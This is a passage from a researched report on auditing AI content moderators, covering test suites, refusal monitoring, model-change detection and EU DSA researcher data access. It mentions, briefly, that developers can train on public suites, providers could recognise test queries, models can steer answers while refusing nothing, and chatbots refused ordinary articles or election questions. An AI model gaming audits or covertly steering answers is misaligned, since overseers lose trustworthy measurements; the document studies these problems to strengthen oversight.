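Wang and Song found 26 HateCheck cases that all four models got wrong by the test's labels, about ten times as many as they would expect if the models' errors were independent. Almost all were abuse of individuals or of unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels this harmless because it does not attack a protected group. A platform that bans harassment would be right to remove it, so the score in such a case measures how far the platform's rules differ from HateCheck's.

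The problem is larger with real posts. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) examined more than 193,000 decisions that a model had made on Reddit posts, none of them used for live enforcement. An LLM checked whether the written rules could justify each decision. About 80% of the model's "missed" violations were defensible under those rules, often because the human moderators had applied unwritten norms or the rules allowed either decision. When the LLM checked the same 37,286 decisions against more detailed versions of the rules, the share of cases in which either outcome was defensible fell by 10.8 percentage points.

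Both researchers work at Reddit, and another LLM might have judged the decisions more strictly. "Defensible" is also too weak a standard for equal treatment. If the rules allow a moderator to either remove or keep an insult, the moderator could remove it whenever it targets Muslims and keep it whenever it targets Christians, and every decision would be defensible.

Paired tests partly avoid the problem of deciding whether a post should come down, because the examiner only needs to know that both versions should get the same decision. Knowing that still requires interpreting the policy. A rulebook may protect religions but not occupations, and immigrants less than ethnic groups. A remark about burning may also be more threatening next to a photo of a mosque if somebody attacked a mosque in the same town last week. The examiner should therefore name the rule that makes the two cases equal,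 so that the platform can dispute the interpretation.

Suites can also include cases where the moderator should answer that it needs more information. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules and includes 2,166 cases with images and text. Experts marked some as "underdetermined", meaning that a missing fact about the audience or purpose could change the decision. The town-hall photo without the story about the swimming pool might be such a case. The best of ten models scored 64.5 out of 100 at telling decidable cases from underdetermined ones. A model that guesses in such cases may still match the expected label fairly often, so an ordinary suite would not expose the weakness.

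### Public, secret and rotating suites

Röttger and colleagues published all of HateCheck, so anyone can check its labels, but developers can also train on it. They suggested writing similar cases as extra training data. Such training can improve a moderation model, but it makes the suite less useful as a test. A high score may mean that the model has learned to handle negation, or only that it has seen these sentences before. A bad result on a public suite is more convincing. In Wang and Song's study, the gap for women remained even though developers had years to train on the cases.

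A secret test suite is harder to train on but also harder to contest. If an auditor announces that a platform failed 12% of secret cases, the platform cannot show that some of the expected answers are wrong under its rules. A platform could object to HateCheck's label for "You are human garbage" on those grounds. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the auditor picked the cases after seeing the results.

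Keeping the suite sealed until after the test would solve much of this. Before the test, the auditor publishes the method, some sample cases and a cryptographic fingerprint of the full suite, which is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. Priest fingerprinted the sample of complaints this way before creating any of the rewrites. After the test, the auditor releases the cases so that the platform and outside groups can challenge the labels. The auditor then retires the suite and writes a new one for the next year.

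Running a test suite on the live service also reveals its cases to the platform, even if the auditor never publishes them, because the platform's servers receive them. Changing the group names in old templates would not help much, since a developer can train on the pattern. New suites need new templates, which cost money to write and may be harder or easier than the old ones. To keep results comparable, the auditor could run both suites on the same version of the moderator before retiring the old suite.

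Even a perfect score has limited value because, as Röttger and colleagues stress, passing a test shows only the absence of one particular weakness. A moderation system that handles 500 pairs in well-formed English may still fail on sarcasm, screenshots or newly coined slurs.

### Pooling tests without sharing them

Organisations that support Muslims, disabled people or speakers of Maltese each know of cases that a general auditor would miss, but they may not want to share them. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine tests from separate auditors. Each auditor sends its own queries to the moderator and, for each of two groups, shares only how many queries concerned that group and how many of those the moderator flagged. Adding up these numbers across auditors gives the same result as one audit of all the queries.

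In a simulation with public comments, one model flagged comments about Muslims as toxic about 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. When the researchers divided the comments very unevenly among 20 auditors, many auditors measured a difference in the opposite direction. Adding up the auditors' counts fixes this, but averaging their individual results does not, because some auditors have hardly any comments about one of the groups.

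The weakness is that auditors cannot verify one another's numbers. In the simplest version of the scheme, two dishonest auditors joining the 20 honest ones could make the model look fair by inventing counts. The researchers therefore have the auditors report in many small rounds, and give less weight to any auditor whose new figures do not fit its earlier ones. With this defence, clearly unfair models never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the limit were harder to judge correctly. An auditor who invented one false rate at the start and stuck to it would presumably also be harder to catch, since the defence relies on inconsistency.

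The measure is also poorly suited to testing equal treatment, because it compares how often the model flags comments about two groups, and the comments about one group may really be more toxic. Pooling paired tests would avoid this problem. McNemar's statistic needs only the number of pairs in which the moderator removed only version A and the number in which it removed only version B. Five organisations could each test 100 private pairs, report their two counts and reach the totals of 30 and 12 without showing one another any posts. A regulator could then ask each organisation for a few randomly chosen pairs and run them again, which would make it much riskier to invent counts.

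## Monitoring AI moderators from outside by repeated queries

Anyone with an account and a modest budget can send the same texts to an AI system month after month and record the answers. A lasting change in the answers suggests that the system has changed. Researchers have mostly tried this on chatbots, which moderate by refusing to answer. The DSA's definition of content moderation covers material that users post, so a chatbot's refusal is not quite equivalent to removing a post, but the same method can be used to monitor systems that moderate posts.

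### Wikipedia articles as test material

AI Watchman, the monitoring system described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, uses texts that a moderator should have little reason to block. Its developers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on these topics, kept one fixed version of each, and machine-translated them into Chinese.

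In the summer of 2025, the researchers began sending the English articles to OpenAI's moderation service every week. Every two weeks, they also asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each article, adding GPT-5 after its release in August. DeepSeek received the articles in both languages.

The moderation service returns a flag, which is easy to count. For the chatbots, the researchers read the first round of answers, listed typical refusal phrases such as "I can't comply with", and used software to search for those phrases in later answers. They also counted a request as refused if an error message blocked it. From mid-August, if a GPT model returned a message that an article was too long, they shortened the article and tried again, and counted a refusal only if the second attempt also failed.

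GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 (1.2% against 3.9%), as OpenAI had said it would, but almost all of the difference comes from refusals that cited length. These made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5% of GPT-5's. Without them, both rates would be a little over 1%, so GPT-5 may just be more willing to repeat long texts. The researchers doubt that length was always the real reason. GPT-4.1 refused an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long, yet it repeated longer articles in more than 380 cases.

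The count also leaves out indirect refusals. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or left out passages. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) warns that a model can have a 0% refusal rate on a test while heavily steering its answers, and *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models shifted towards deflection when users wrote in Chinese. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude models refuse less than their predecessors, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they comply more.

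Someone monitoring a social network by counting removals could make the same mistake. If the network began hiding borderline posts from most users instead of removing them, it would appear to have become more lenient.

### Separating change from noise

AI Watchman recorded two increases in refusals that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation service did not show this increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards.

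These percentages are based on very few articles. GPT-5's 20% was two articles, so the category apparently contained only ten. With 52 categories and several models, a jump of two articles somewhere is likely even if nothing has changed. The regular rounds sent each article only once, so they gave no measure of this noise.

The researchers therefore sent four articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

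| Article | Result in the regular rounds | Explicit refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---:|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

In the other 12 runs of "Abortion", GPT-4.1 did not openly refuse but still failed to repeat the text. The September refusals were clearly not flukes. It is harder to tell whether GPT-4.1 had become stricter, because nobody had run the articles 100 times in August. GPT-4.1 could have had a 75% chance of refusing "Anti-abortion movements" all along and, by luck, not refused it in the regular rounds. Luck is a weaker explanation for "Abortion", because with a constant 88% chance of an explicit refusal, GPT-4.1 would have gone two earlier rounds in a row without one only about 1% of the time.

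A better design would send each text at least twice in every round. Disagreement within a round measures noise, and any additional disagreement between rounds points to a real change. The obstacle is cost, since one round cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly rounds for a year would therefore cost between $11,180 and $14,300 before any repeats. A cheaper option is to run a few dozen fixed texts 100 times at the start, as a baseline for comparison if auditors later suspect a change.

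Measuring a change accurately does not establish its cause. The researchers note that Texas legislators passed a bill on 3 September allowing lawsuits against people who distribute abortion medication, but call any connection speculation. They are right to be cautious, because almost any jump in a politically sensitive category will coincide with something in the news.

### Election questions in ten languages

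In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) examined how chatbots handled questions about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Their largest test used Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. They wrote 50 questions that citizens might ask about each election and had them translated to ask in ten languages. Software then put each question to Copilot's web interface twice in each language, for 2,000 queries in total.

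Blocked answers were easy to recognise because Copilot displayed a fixed message saying it could not respond to the topic. The web page's code suggested that Microsoft had added a separate blocking layer in May 2024. Copilot blocked 93% of English questions about the European election but 23% of Greek ones. For the American election, it blocked 96% of questions in English and 20% in German. It blocked Polish and Spanish questions more often than German ones, so a smaller language did not always mean less blocking.

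Blocking also varied by topic, at least in some languages. When the researchers changed only the election-related keyword in a question, Copilot blocked 91% of the American versions and 72% of the European ones across five languages. In Dutch, it blocked 74% of the American versions and 39% of the European ones, so Dutch voters were less likely to run into the block when they asked about their own election.

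The researchers also tested Gemini and ChatGPT by hand, with 100 prompts in five languages. Gemini blocked 98% of them, while ChatGPT blocked hardly any. Some of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, including a claim that no EU country makes voting compulsory.

Three months later, Stanusch and colleagues put 50 of the European questions to Copilot again in four languages. Blocking had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, with all four languages now at roughly 30%. The researchers had come across the change by accident. They did the second test by hand, but with 50 questions per language, neither the manual testing nor chance is likely to explain a drop of 60 percentage points.

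Copilot now treated the languages more equally, but only because it blocked far less in the languages where it had been strict. A regulator that had demanded only consistency would have had to call this a success. Stanusch and colleagues consider it a step backwards, because they prefer strict blocking to false information about elections. This is debatable, because blocking a question about how to register also leaves a voter uninformed. To settle the matter, someone would have to check how many of the newly unblocked answers were correct.

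### The public interface may not be the platform's moderator

A platform that uses GPT-4.1 to moderate posts supplies its own policy and thresholds, and perhaps the thread around each post. AI Watchman's results for GPT-4.1 are therefore weak evidence of how such a platform would treat an article on abortion. Even a company's own chatbot can behave differently from the model it offers developers through an API.

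*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the API and chatbot versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by sending both the same prompts within seconds of each other. On average, the API versions were 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and their repeated answers agreed 2.1 percentage points more often. Adding leaked system prompts or changing settings such as temperature did not reliably close the gap. The researchers had to match each chatbot to the closest API model because companies don't disclose exactly which version users get.

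The gap between API and web answers can be far larger on a contested question. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked several models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 75 through the API, but 13 of its 15 answers on the web were 0. A few months earlier, Grok 4's web answers had ranged from 10 to 92, then settled at 70 to 75 within two weeks, while its API average stayed at 25. Anyone monitoring only the API would have missed the change that users saw. The study covers a single claim, so it cannot show how common such gaps are.

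Outsiders who query a model through a third-party platform also can't be sure they are reaching the model named. *KBF* (2026) checked models offered by eleven such platforms and found answers inconsistent with the named model in 12 of the 42 combinations of model and platform. Outsiders should therefore query the original provider where possible.

An outsider generally has to post something to test the moderation system a social network actually uses, and the results apply only to the accounts used. For instance, X's rules allowed exemptions for accounts with more than 25,000 followers, which a test with ten new accounts would not reveal. Test posts, like a test suite, also cannot measure the error rate on real traffic. An outsider also cannot reasonably publish hundreds of threats to see which ones stay up.

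### Cheap alarms for unannounced changes

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper way to detect that a model has changed than sending it thousands of articles. Each query contains only the letter "x", and the method records the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its answer. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the method compares the averages of adjacent windows of 24 hourly queries. It reports a change only if the difference is large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level. Hourly monitoring of one model costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

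The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer models) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. When the researchers asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not answer.

They found no change at any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints. These apparently included GPT-4.1, which they were tracking in August 2025, around the time AI Watchman recorded a rise in refusals. A new filter for particular topics could explain both results, because the letter "x" would not trigger it. But the change may also have been too small to set off the alarm, or some of the rise may have been noise.

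In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a method that detects changes to a model from its answers alone, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway returned token probabilities. They look for prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature 0, the model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can make one clearly more likely.

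Each day the team sends five such prompts three times each. If a tie is exact and the model has not changed, the three answers to a prompt will agree a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five prompts on only about one day in 1,000 (0.25⁵), so if it happens several days in a row, the model has almost certainly changed. In 23 days, the team found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints. One matched a provider's public changelog, which recorded that the provider had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

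The same idea could work for moderation. A post that a moderator removes in about half of runs is a poor test of accuracy, because people probably disagree about it too, but it is a sensitive test of change. If a new prompt raised the removal probability of the town-hall post from 70% to 90%, 100 runs before and 100 runs after would almost certainly show the difference. The moderator would remove a blatant threat every time under both prompts, so testing with one would not reveal the change.

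An alarm of this kind does not show whether the policy or the hardware changed. Providers could also learn to recognise the test queries and keep those answers stable. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring answers of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 on that gateway. Whatever the reason for the rule, it makes one-token monitoring there more expensive.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

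*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that queries alone can reveal a failure but can hardly rule failures out, because there are too many possible inputs. The result also depends on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the test can fix those cases and leave the underlying fault. With queries alone, an auditor also cannot separate a model from the filters around it, which is the difficulty with GPT-4.1's refusals about abortion.

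They want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's weights and internal computations, which an auditor could use to search systematically for misspellings that get a slur past a moderator, instead of guessing them. They use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to documentation, code, training data and the company's own test results. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work at the company's offices or through an interface that lets them run analyses without copying the model.

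*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works regardless of the system's internal design, makes audits easy to repeat, and carries less risk of leaks than deeper access. Outside auditors also don't need the company's cooperation, so they can publish results it dislikes without losing a contract.

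The paper goes too far in claiming that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That holds only if the auditor queries the system that people use, and the Grok results show how wrong this assumption can be. Otherwise the two positions are compatible. An auditor can find out whether Copilot blocks more questions in English than in Greek with 2,000 queries, and access to the weights would add little. But queries alone can't show that a moderator has no serious weakness in Greek. The company's log of prompt edits would probably help more than the weights in finding out why a moderator changed.

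### What a yearly audit misses

An audit result can go out of date before the next audit begins. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and one could no longer be accessed by the same route. The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. Given identical prompts, it still preferred founders from elite universities, but the preference had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

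Providers' notice periods for such changes ranged from zero to six months, so a platform that rents its moderation model may have little warning that an earlier audit no longer applies. Moderation services also drift. Kath and colleagues cite research in which toxicity scores from Google's Perspective changed enough over time to alter the ranking of models evaluated with it.

If a faulty prompt makes a moderator remove harmless Polish posts for six weeks, a test on one random day of the year has only about a 12% chance of falling within those weeks. A monthly test is certain to fall within them, but it must include enough Polish posts to reveal the fault. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulated a drifting platform over 12 rounds, with timing modelled on the DSA. A single audit detected the drift after 5.0 rounds on average, regular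 audits after 2.0 and four randomly timed audits after 1.3. The expected delay for the random audits was 1.6 rounds, so their advantage over regular ones is probably smaller than the observed average suggests. Detection alone did not help users, because the simulated fault continued until somebody corrected it.

Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes and a version number on every answer. Cheap outside monitoring could help DSA auditors decide when to look more closely. The auditor has to cover the whole year, but the platform may not have kept its old prompts or models. An outsider would still have dated records that the platform could not edit. An unexplained jump in those records could also count as an outside indication of a breach, which can oblige the auditor to test the moderator directly.

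## Data access for vetted researchers

Outsiders who send queries to an AI moderator cannot see the posts it has already removed, the prompt it used or how often human reviewers overruled it. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to request data from very large platforms. It has separate routes for public and non-public data, and most of the data needed to study an AI moderator is non-public.

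### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers, including staff of non-profit organisations, apply directly to the platform, which must give them access without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need to study systemic risks.

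Public data can show that a post has disappeared, if the researcher saved a copy earlier. But it often cannot show whether the platform or the user deleted the post, and it rarely shows whether a person or an AI moderator made the decision.

Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act covers researchers' access to non-public data. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, commit to publishing their results free of charge, and apply to a Digital Services Coordinator instead of the platform. They may request any type of data that meets the legal conditions, according to *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator.

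Researchers using either route must link their project to systemic risks. For a study of AI moderation, this should be fairly easy, because the risks listed in the DSA include the spread of illegal content and harm to freedom of expression and non-discrimination.

### From the data catalogue to the results

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, adopted in July 2025, sets out the procedure for accessing non-public data. Each very large platform must publish a catalogue that describes the data it holds and suggests how researchers could access them. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers can request data it omits.

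Researchers apply through an online portal. They describe the data, explain why the project needs it and for how long, disclose their funding, and set out the privacy and security risks and the safeguards they will use. They can apply to the coordinator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base, but the coordinator in the platform's country always makes the decision. For most large social networks, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

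If the coordinator approves the application, it grants the applicants vetted status for that project and sends the platform a "reasoned request". The request specifies the data, the deadline for providing it and the method of access. The coordinator also publishes a summary in the portal.

The platform can ask for changes on two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. If the coordinator rejects its arguments, the platform can propose mediation at its own expense, but the coordinator doesn't have to take part.

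| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Asking for changes | Platform | 15 days |
| Deciding on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Proposing mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choosing a mediator and starting | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Both | 40 working days |

Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, estimates that the data access process can take up to 150 working days without extensions. That figure excludes the time for proposing mediation and choosing a mediator, which can add another 25 working days. A researcher with a one-year contract could therefore spend more than half of it waiting for access.

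The platform then either sends the data to the researchers or lets them analyse it in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that they cannot copy the data from. The platform must also provide the documentation they need to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. It may not restrict the use of standard analysis tools unless the reasoned request specifies the restriction.

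### An application to test an AI moderator

Suppose a platform based in Ireland starts using an LLM to judge borderline threats that human reviewers used to handle. Researchers want to know whether the LLM treats posts in German, Polish and Maltese equally. They could present this as a study of risks to non-discrimination and freedom of expression, and of how well the LLM limits the spread of illegal threats.

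They would request data from the three months before the switch and the three months after it. For each language and period, the platform would draw 2,000 posts removed as threats, or all of them if there were fewer, and 10,000 public posts that it left up. That makes up to 72,000 posts. The platform would oversample posts that its classifier had scored as risky and state each post's chance of selection. They would need the following fields:

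| Data | Why the researchers need it | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Removed posts, with images and thread | Experts can label them again and find wrongful removals | Privacy of users and of people they mention |
| Posts left up, with images and thread | Experts can find the threats that the system missed | Privacy of many people who broke no rule |
| Classifier score, thresholds and the stage that decided | Shows whether the classifier, the LLM or a person made the error | Security, because users could learn to stay just below a threshold |
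| Version of the policy, including internal guidelines | Shows which rule applied that day | Confidentiality |
| Model version, settings and prompt | Separates changes in the system from changes in what people post | Trade secrets and security |
| Human reviewer's decision, and whether the reviewer saw the LLM's suggestion first | Shows whether people correct the LLM or merely approve its suggestions | Privacy of staff |
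| Appeals and their results | Shows how many errors the platform corrects, and in which languages | Privacy of users |
| Size of the account and any special status | Shows whether prominent users get different treatment | Users might be identifiable |

The regulation's recitals support much of this list. Their examples of data that researchers can request include data on moderation systems, changelogs and archives of moderated content. Van de Kerkhof still considers it unclear whether the right covers internal policy documents or inferred data, which a platform derives from users' activity. A platform could argue that a classifier score is inferred data and that a prompt is an internal policy document. The recitals favour the researchers on both points, but they are not binding.

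Replacing usernames with codes does little to protect the privacy of people whose posts are still online, because anyone can search for the wording. But those posts are already public. Removed posts can be more sensitive, for instance if one was taken down for revealing somebody's address, so a secure environment would be a sensible choice. Its operator has to give each researcher a personal login, log all access and provide enough computing power for the project.

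Working in such an environment makes labelling harder. Vetted researchers may share the data only with people named in the application, all of whom must belong to a research organisation. The team therefore could not simply hire freelance Maltese speakers to label posts, and replacing a labeller who left would require a new application.

The platform would probably object most strongly to disclosing the prompt. Under the recitals, commercial considerations may justify a different method of access but not an automatic refusal. The coordinator also has to consider how far the planned safeguards reduce any security risk. If the coordinator still thought the prompt too dangerous to show, the researchers could ask for a code identifying each version and the dates the platform used it. They could then see whether decisions changed when the prompt changed, but not which words were responsible.

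Some of the data may be unavailable even through a reasoned request, because the platform has deleted the removed posts or never recorded which prompt decided each case.

### Whether researchers can demand new tests

A log normally contains one decision per post, so measuring the flip rate requires running the posts through the moderation system again. Article 40(4) probably doesn't entitle researchers to demand a rerun.

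Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the 2025 regulation defines "data". She says platforms exploit this gap by treating data as predefined, aggregated and anonymised datasets. This reading is too narrow, since the recitals mention individual users' histories. But the recitals also accept that a platform may lack data because it does not exist, and the result of a rerun does not exist until someone runs the test. They mention the results of A/B tests, in which a platform tries out two versions of a feature, but the platform has already run those tests.

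The recitals allow "other access modalities" that the platform sets up. Researchers could argue that these include a tool for rerunning posts, but this seems a stretch, because an access modality is a way of reaching existing data, and a rerun creates new data. Auditors have a stronger case for rerunning posts, because the rules on audits expressly provide for tests.

Researchers could still learn something about repeatability from existing records. They could request the results of any repeated runs the platform has done for its own quality checks, or search the log for pairs of identical posts that the moderator decided separately under the same version. If 150 of 3,000 such pairs received different decisions, the flip rate for these posts would be about 5%, though some of those differences could come from the surrounding threads. If the platform stores its first decision and applies it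 to every later copy, the moderator will look perfectly repeatable.

If the platform uses an open-weight model, researchers who obtain the prompt and settings could run their own copy in the secure environment. They should first check that the copy reproduces most of the logged decisions, because a small difference in the set-up could change the results. If the model is proprietary, they would need the owner's cooperation.

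### The first year of applications

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, expected heavy demand before applications opened. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) collected 116 responses between March and May 2025. Of these researchers, 103 planned to submit a total of 602 applications within a year, 448 of them in the first six months. Fifty-five percent expected to request data about platforms' systems or governance, the category that includes moderation.

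Applications opened on 29 October 2025, when the regulation came into force. By 19 May 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*. That is about a ninth of the number that the survey respondents alone had planned to submit in the first six months. The applications mainly concerned social media and dealt with illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features.

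The barriers that survey respondents reported may partly explain the shortfall. The most common was funding, which 58% mentioned, followed by the application process (47%) and compliance requirements (45%). In addition, 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying the platforms. Stating a plan in a survey also takes much less effort than completing an application, which can take months.

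In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) document the refusal of their team's application to study paid political content on TikTok. Romania's 2024 presidential election had prompted the team, based at two Dutch universities, to apply. They asked for some of the same material as the model application, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines. They applied through the Dutch coordinator as soon as the portal became available. On 19 February 2026, Coimisiún na Meán refused the application because it failed five of the seven conditions.

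The researchers had not proved that they qualified for vetted status, partly because they had submitted documents in a language that the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, does not accept. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* states that it assesses only applications and documents in English or Irish. The regulator also wanted more information about the researchers' independence from commercial interests, their security measures, why they needed the data for the requested period, and how they would publish results without exposing personal data.

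Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They treated the application like a grant proposal, but now think a university should prepare it as a legal case, involving its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also applied before the regulator issued detailed guidance. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the publication of that guidance the day after the refusal. The guidance covers the criteria for vetted status and what the regulator expects on data protection, security and proportionality.

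A Commission official said that nobody had obtained data by 20 May 2026 but that the process was improving, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). In September, Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS told a conference that coordinators had not yet approved any applications for non-public data, as Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Coordinators were going through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval.

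The number of services that researchers can study has nevertheless grown, because Article 40 now also covers Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT.

### Objections from platforms and researchers

While the Commission was preparing the rules, platforms argued that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly. In Bruns's account, Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell this data. That is a good answer for public posts but a weaker one for removed posts, which a platform would not normally sell. For those, the better answer is the secure environment and the coordinator's power to withdraw access from researchers who no longer meet the conditions.

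The law firm Matheson says it is difficult to judge confidentiality claims and to decide whether a project contributes to the understanding of systemic risks. If a coordinator gets this wrong, the platform can ask for changes. It can also appeal under Ireland's Broadcasting Act if it believes the researchers are entitled to no data at all. Researchers have less influence once they have applied. Van de Kerkhof notes that they can suggest a method of access but have no formal role when the coordinator discusses it with the platform.

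Researchers also object that they have to specify data they cannot see. Weller called the data catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. The regulation allows researchers to request data outside the catalogues, and the published summaries of approved requests are meant to help later applicants. The first applicants had no summaries to consult because coordinators publish them only after approving a request.

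CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* criticises the rule that applicants must justify requesting data that is available elsewhere, because access to public data has not worked well. The recitals accept poor quality or an unsuitable format as a justification, but van de Kerkhof warns that applicants may have to evaluate the platform's existing data tools to prove either problem. Of the 27 researchers in the Irish survey who had used a platform's access programme, two received everything they had requested, 16 received part of it and nine received nothing.

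The restrictions on sharing also make results hard to verify. Vetted researchers are not allowed to show the data to a journal's reviewers or reuse it in another project. They must also apply separately for each platform, so a team comparing the AI moderators of TikTok and Instagram would have to apply twice. The restrictions protect users. Another team can request the same data to check a result, but the platform may have deleted some of it by then. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review. In the meantime, researchers could publish their codebook, their software and the counts behind each error rate.

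### The fine on X

The Commission has already enforced the rules on public data. On 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), €40 million of the total was for obstructing researchers. The decision also covered X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. Details became public in January 2026, when Republicans on a US congressional committee released a partly redacted copy of the decision.

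For the first five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. It sometimes left applicants without a reply for more than a month but expected them to answer its questions within two weeks. Rejected applicants could pay for access, but the level that approved researchers received cost at least $5,000 a month.

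X argued that data protection prevented it from accepting researchers outside the EU. The Commission replied that Article 40(12) does not restrict where researchers live, and that X is responsible for making any transfer of data abroad lawful. X also wanted research to focus directly and exclusively on systemic risks in the EU. The Commission considered this too narrow, because a study of how people use X in several countries can help explain risks in the EU.

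For outside tests of moderation, the most useful part of the decision is the Commission's finding that X's terms contradicted Article 40(12) by prohibiting researchers from scraping public data. Eligible researchers may scrape without asking the platform first, although they risk a temporary block until they prove that they qualify. They could therefore save public posts every hour and check which ones disappear, but they would miss posts removed before becoming visible.

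On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for complying with the rules on transparency and researchers' access, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan, so the changes are due by about mid-January 2027.

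X is also challenging the fine at the EU's General Court. In a statement quoted by Bitdefender, it accused the Commission of a superficial investigation and a "tortured interpretation" of the law. Elon Musk and the related company X.AI Holdings have brought separate cases. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists eight arguments by X.AI Holdings. One is that Article 40(12) does not contain the duties on the scope and method of access that the Commission read into it.

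In September, the United States asked to intervene in support of X and Musk. Its main objections are that the Commission overstepped its territorial powers and held Musk and separate companies liable for X's conduct (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission answered that it had a solid case and was ready to defend it in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

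If the court annulled the decision only because the Commission had held the wrong parties liable, it might not decide what Article 40(12) requires. But if the court agreed with X.AI Holdings about researchers' access, platforms could again try to ban scraping, and outsiders would find it harder to monitor which posts disappear.

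## Tests and inspections by regulators

The UK's regulator can make a platform run old posts through its AI moderator again, which vetted researchers probably cannot do. In the EU, the European Commission can at least order access to the AI moderator. Most official tests so far have been much simpler. Regulators have reported illegal posts and counted how many disappeared, or counted the clicks it takes to file a report.

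### What the Commission may demand

Under Article 40 of the DSA, the Commission can require a platform to provide any data needed to check compliance and to explain how its algorithmic systems are designed, how they work and how it tests them. For example, a platform that had never tested its LLM moderator in Maltese would have to disclose that.

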